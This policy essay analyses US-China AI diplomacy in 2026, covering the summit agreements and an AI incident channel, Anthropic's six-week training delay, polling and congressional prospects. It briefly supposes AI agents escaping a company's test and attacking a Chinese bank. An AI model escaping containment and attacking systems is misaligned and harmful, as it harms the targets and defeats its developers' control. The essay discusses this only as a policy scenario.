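### Two summits and a channel

Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi and Trump had discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing. This time they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

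Both governments published accounts that match on the main points. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI measures seventh of eight. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses almost the same words but calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Trump prefers that term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said the leaders had agreed on it, but the Chinese list refers only to AI. Neither account mentions a limit on training, chips or deployment.

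The channel could still be useful. Suppose AI agents running on American servers attack a Chinese bank. Beijing could use the channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate, and Washington could explain that the agents had escaped from a company's test. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it.

Preventing retaliation does not slow anyone down, though. In the RAND model, a channel would even weaken the case for restraint slightly, because it would make accidents less damaging, unless it also made each government more confident about what the other was doing.

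Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they held hands and hugged briefly but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

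Xi gives up less than it may seem by calling for cooperation, because the country that is behind has more to gain from rules that restrain the leader, and the call commits China to nothing in particular. Xi had also said in September that AI must develop under human control, as Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports. He could make such statements more believable by letting foreign evaluators into a Chinese lab, for example. Trump's refusal also has limits, since a president can oppose worldwide rules and still make a deal with one rival.

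BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and neither government appears to have confirmed the agreement. The September lists don't include it. Bessent, who was back from Shenzhen the next day, told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report of "guardrails" may refer to this narrower agreement. Until one of the governments publishes a text, it is safest to assume that no general agreement on guardrails exists.

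Even Bessent's version would go beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean very little, since it could describe an officer who spends ten seconds approving each target that a computer selects. Neither side could easily check how the other's officers work, and Bessent did not describe a way to do so.

### What one company's delay can achieve

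With governments unwilling to act, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No specific incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

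Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of that time. Such a large difference between the two delays is plausible, because Anthropic's researchers can improve their methods while they wait and other companies have not stopped training. The AI Futures Project wants governments to enforce a much longer slowdown, so a small number suits its argument. But its conclusion would hold even if the real figure were ten times higher, because dangerous capabilities would still be delayed by less than a month.

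The delay is still a costly signal, since Anthropic gave up some time that its competitors could use. It announced the delay 11 days after it went public, when it had new shareholders to answer to. But the signal was only about Anthropic, and the company chose a loss it could bear. The delay of two or three days is about 1% of the average American lead, so Amodei's rule would allow a much longer slowdown if other American companies joined.

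In the same essay, Amodei tried to turn voluntary steps into law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles he proposed for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. The first three could become law without any agreement with China, because they would reveal risks without necessarily slowing anyone much. A speed limit would reduce the United States' lead, so it is most likely to draw Johnson's objection. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI wants to pace development too. If Anthropic and OpenAI support the same limit in Congress, neither has to trust the other to slow down voluntarily.

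### Why public opinion has moved policy so little

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. American policy has not changed in response, which suggests that the government does not simply follow public opinion.

One reason it has not is that a poll measures what people think but not how much they care. AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign, according to Smith's analysis of the results, so few candidates had to fear losing over it. The pollsters also did not ask people to choose between a slower pace and a Chinese lead, the choice that Trump and Johnson present. Some of the 64% would probably change their answer if they thought slowing down meant falling behind, though others might not accept that those were the only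 options.

People who want a slowdown also disagree about what Congress should do. Garekar describes proposals that range from addressing biological and nuclear risks to banning superintelligent AI, and finds that congressional leaders say something should be done but have no firm plans. Companies that oppose a bill have an easier task because they only need to stop it from passing.

Voters have had more success locally. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reports a CNBC count showing that they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states on November 3. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Developers can often build elsewhere, but if enough places refuse, local opposition could slow American AI without any national decision to slow down, and Chinese analysts could mistake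 the slowdown for a change in policy.

The midterms may change national policy on AI oversight sooner than policy on the pace of AI development. Democrats will control Congress from January, and they can hold hearings, demand documents and attach conditions to spending bills. But to pass a limit on the pace of development over Trump's veto, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. That would take many Republican votes unless Trump changed his mind.

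Democrats have not abandoned the competition with China either. Many criticized Trump for selling China advanced chips, so the new Congress might demand both more safety testing at home and tighter export controls. This would be close to what Amodei asked for in September, and Chinese officials would probably respond as they did to his proposal.

### Confirmation of the claim, or a first step?

These events offer a good deal of support for the view that governments will never stop. Both governments carried on even though the heads of several leading labs had asked for a slowdown, most of the American public agreed, and an accident had made the danger easier to imagine. Even Amodei, the most worried of the major speakers, would not support the United States slowing down by more than its lead. The measures agreed at the summits did not require either government to give up anything it wanted,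 so they are weak evidence that either is willing to slow down.

On a more hopeful reading, the dialogue and the channel are a first step, because governments that already talk about accidents can more easily agree on what a dangerous system is, and later on how to limit it. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty against most nuclear tests less than two months later. But both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments into wanting more safety, so the hotline may have had little to do with the treaty. July's accident did not frighten Trump in the same way.

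The refusals are the stronger evidence for now, but they support a narrower conclusion than the claim: governments would not slow down when companies asked them to, on terms that favoured one side and with no way to check the other. Neither government has rejected a limit that would bind both equally, because neither has proposed one. Such a proposal would still have to overcome Trump's disbelief in the danger and the difficulty of inspecting AI, and either could defeat it.

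The next opportunity is the G20 summit in the United States, which Xi intends to attend before the end of the year. The two governments could agree there on what counts as an AI incident and how soon each must report one to the other. Both would give up some secrecy if they had to disclose an embarrassing failure to a rival within, say, 48 hours, so a promise to do so would be better evidence of their commitment than the one they made in September.
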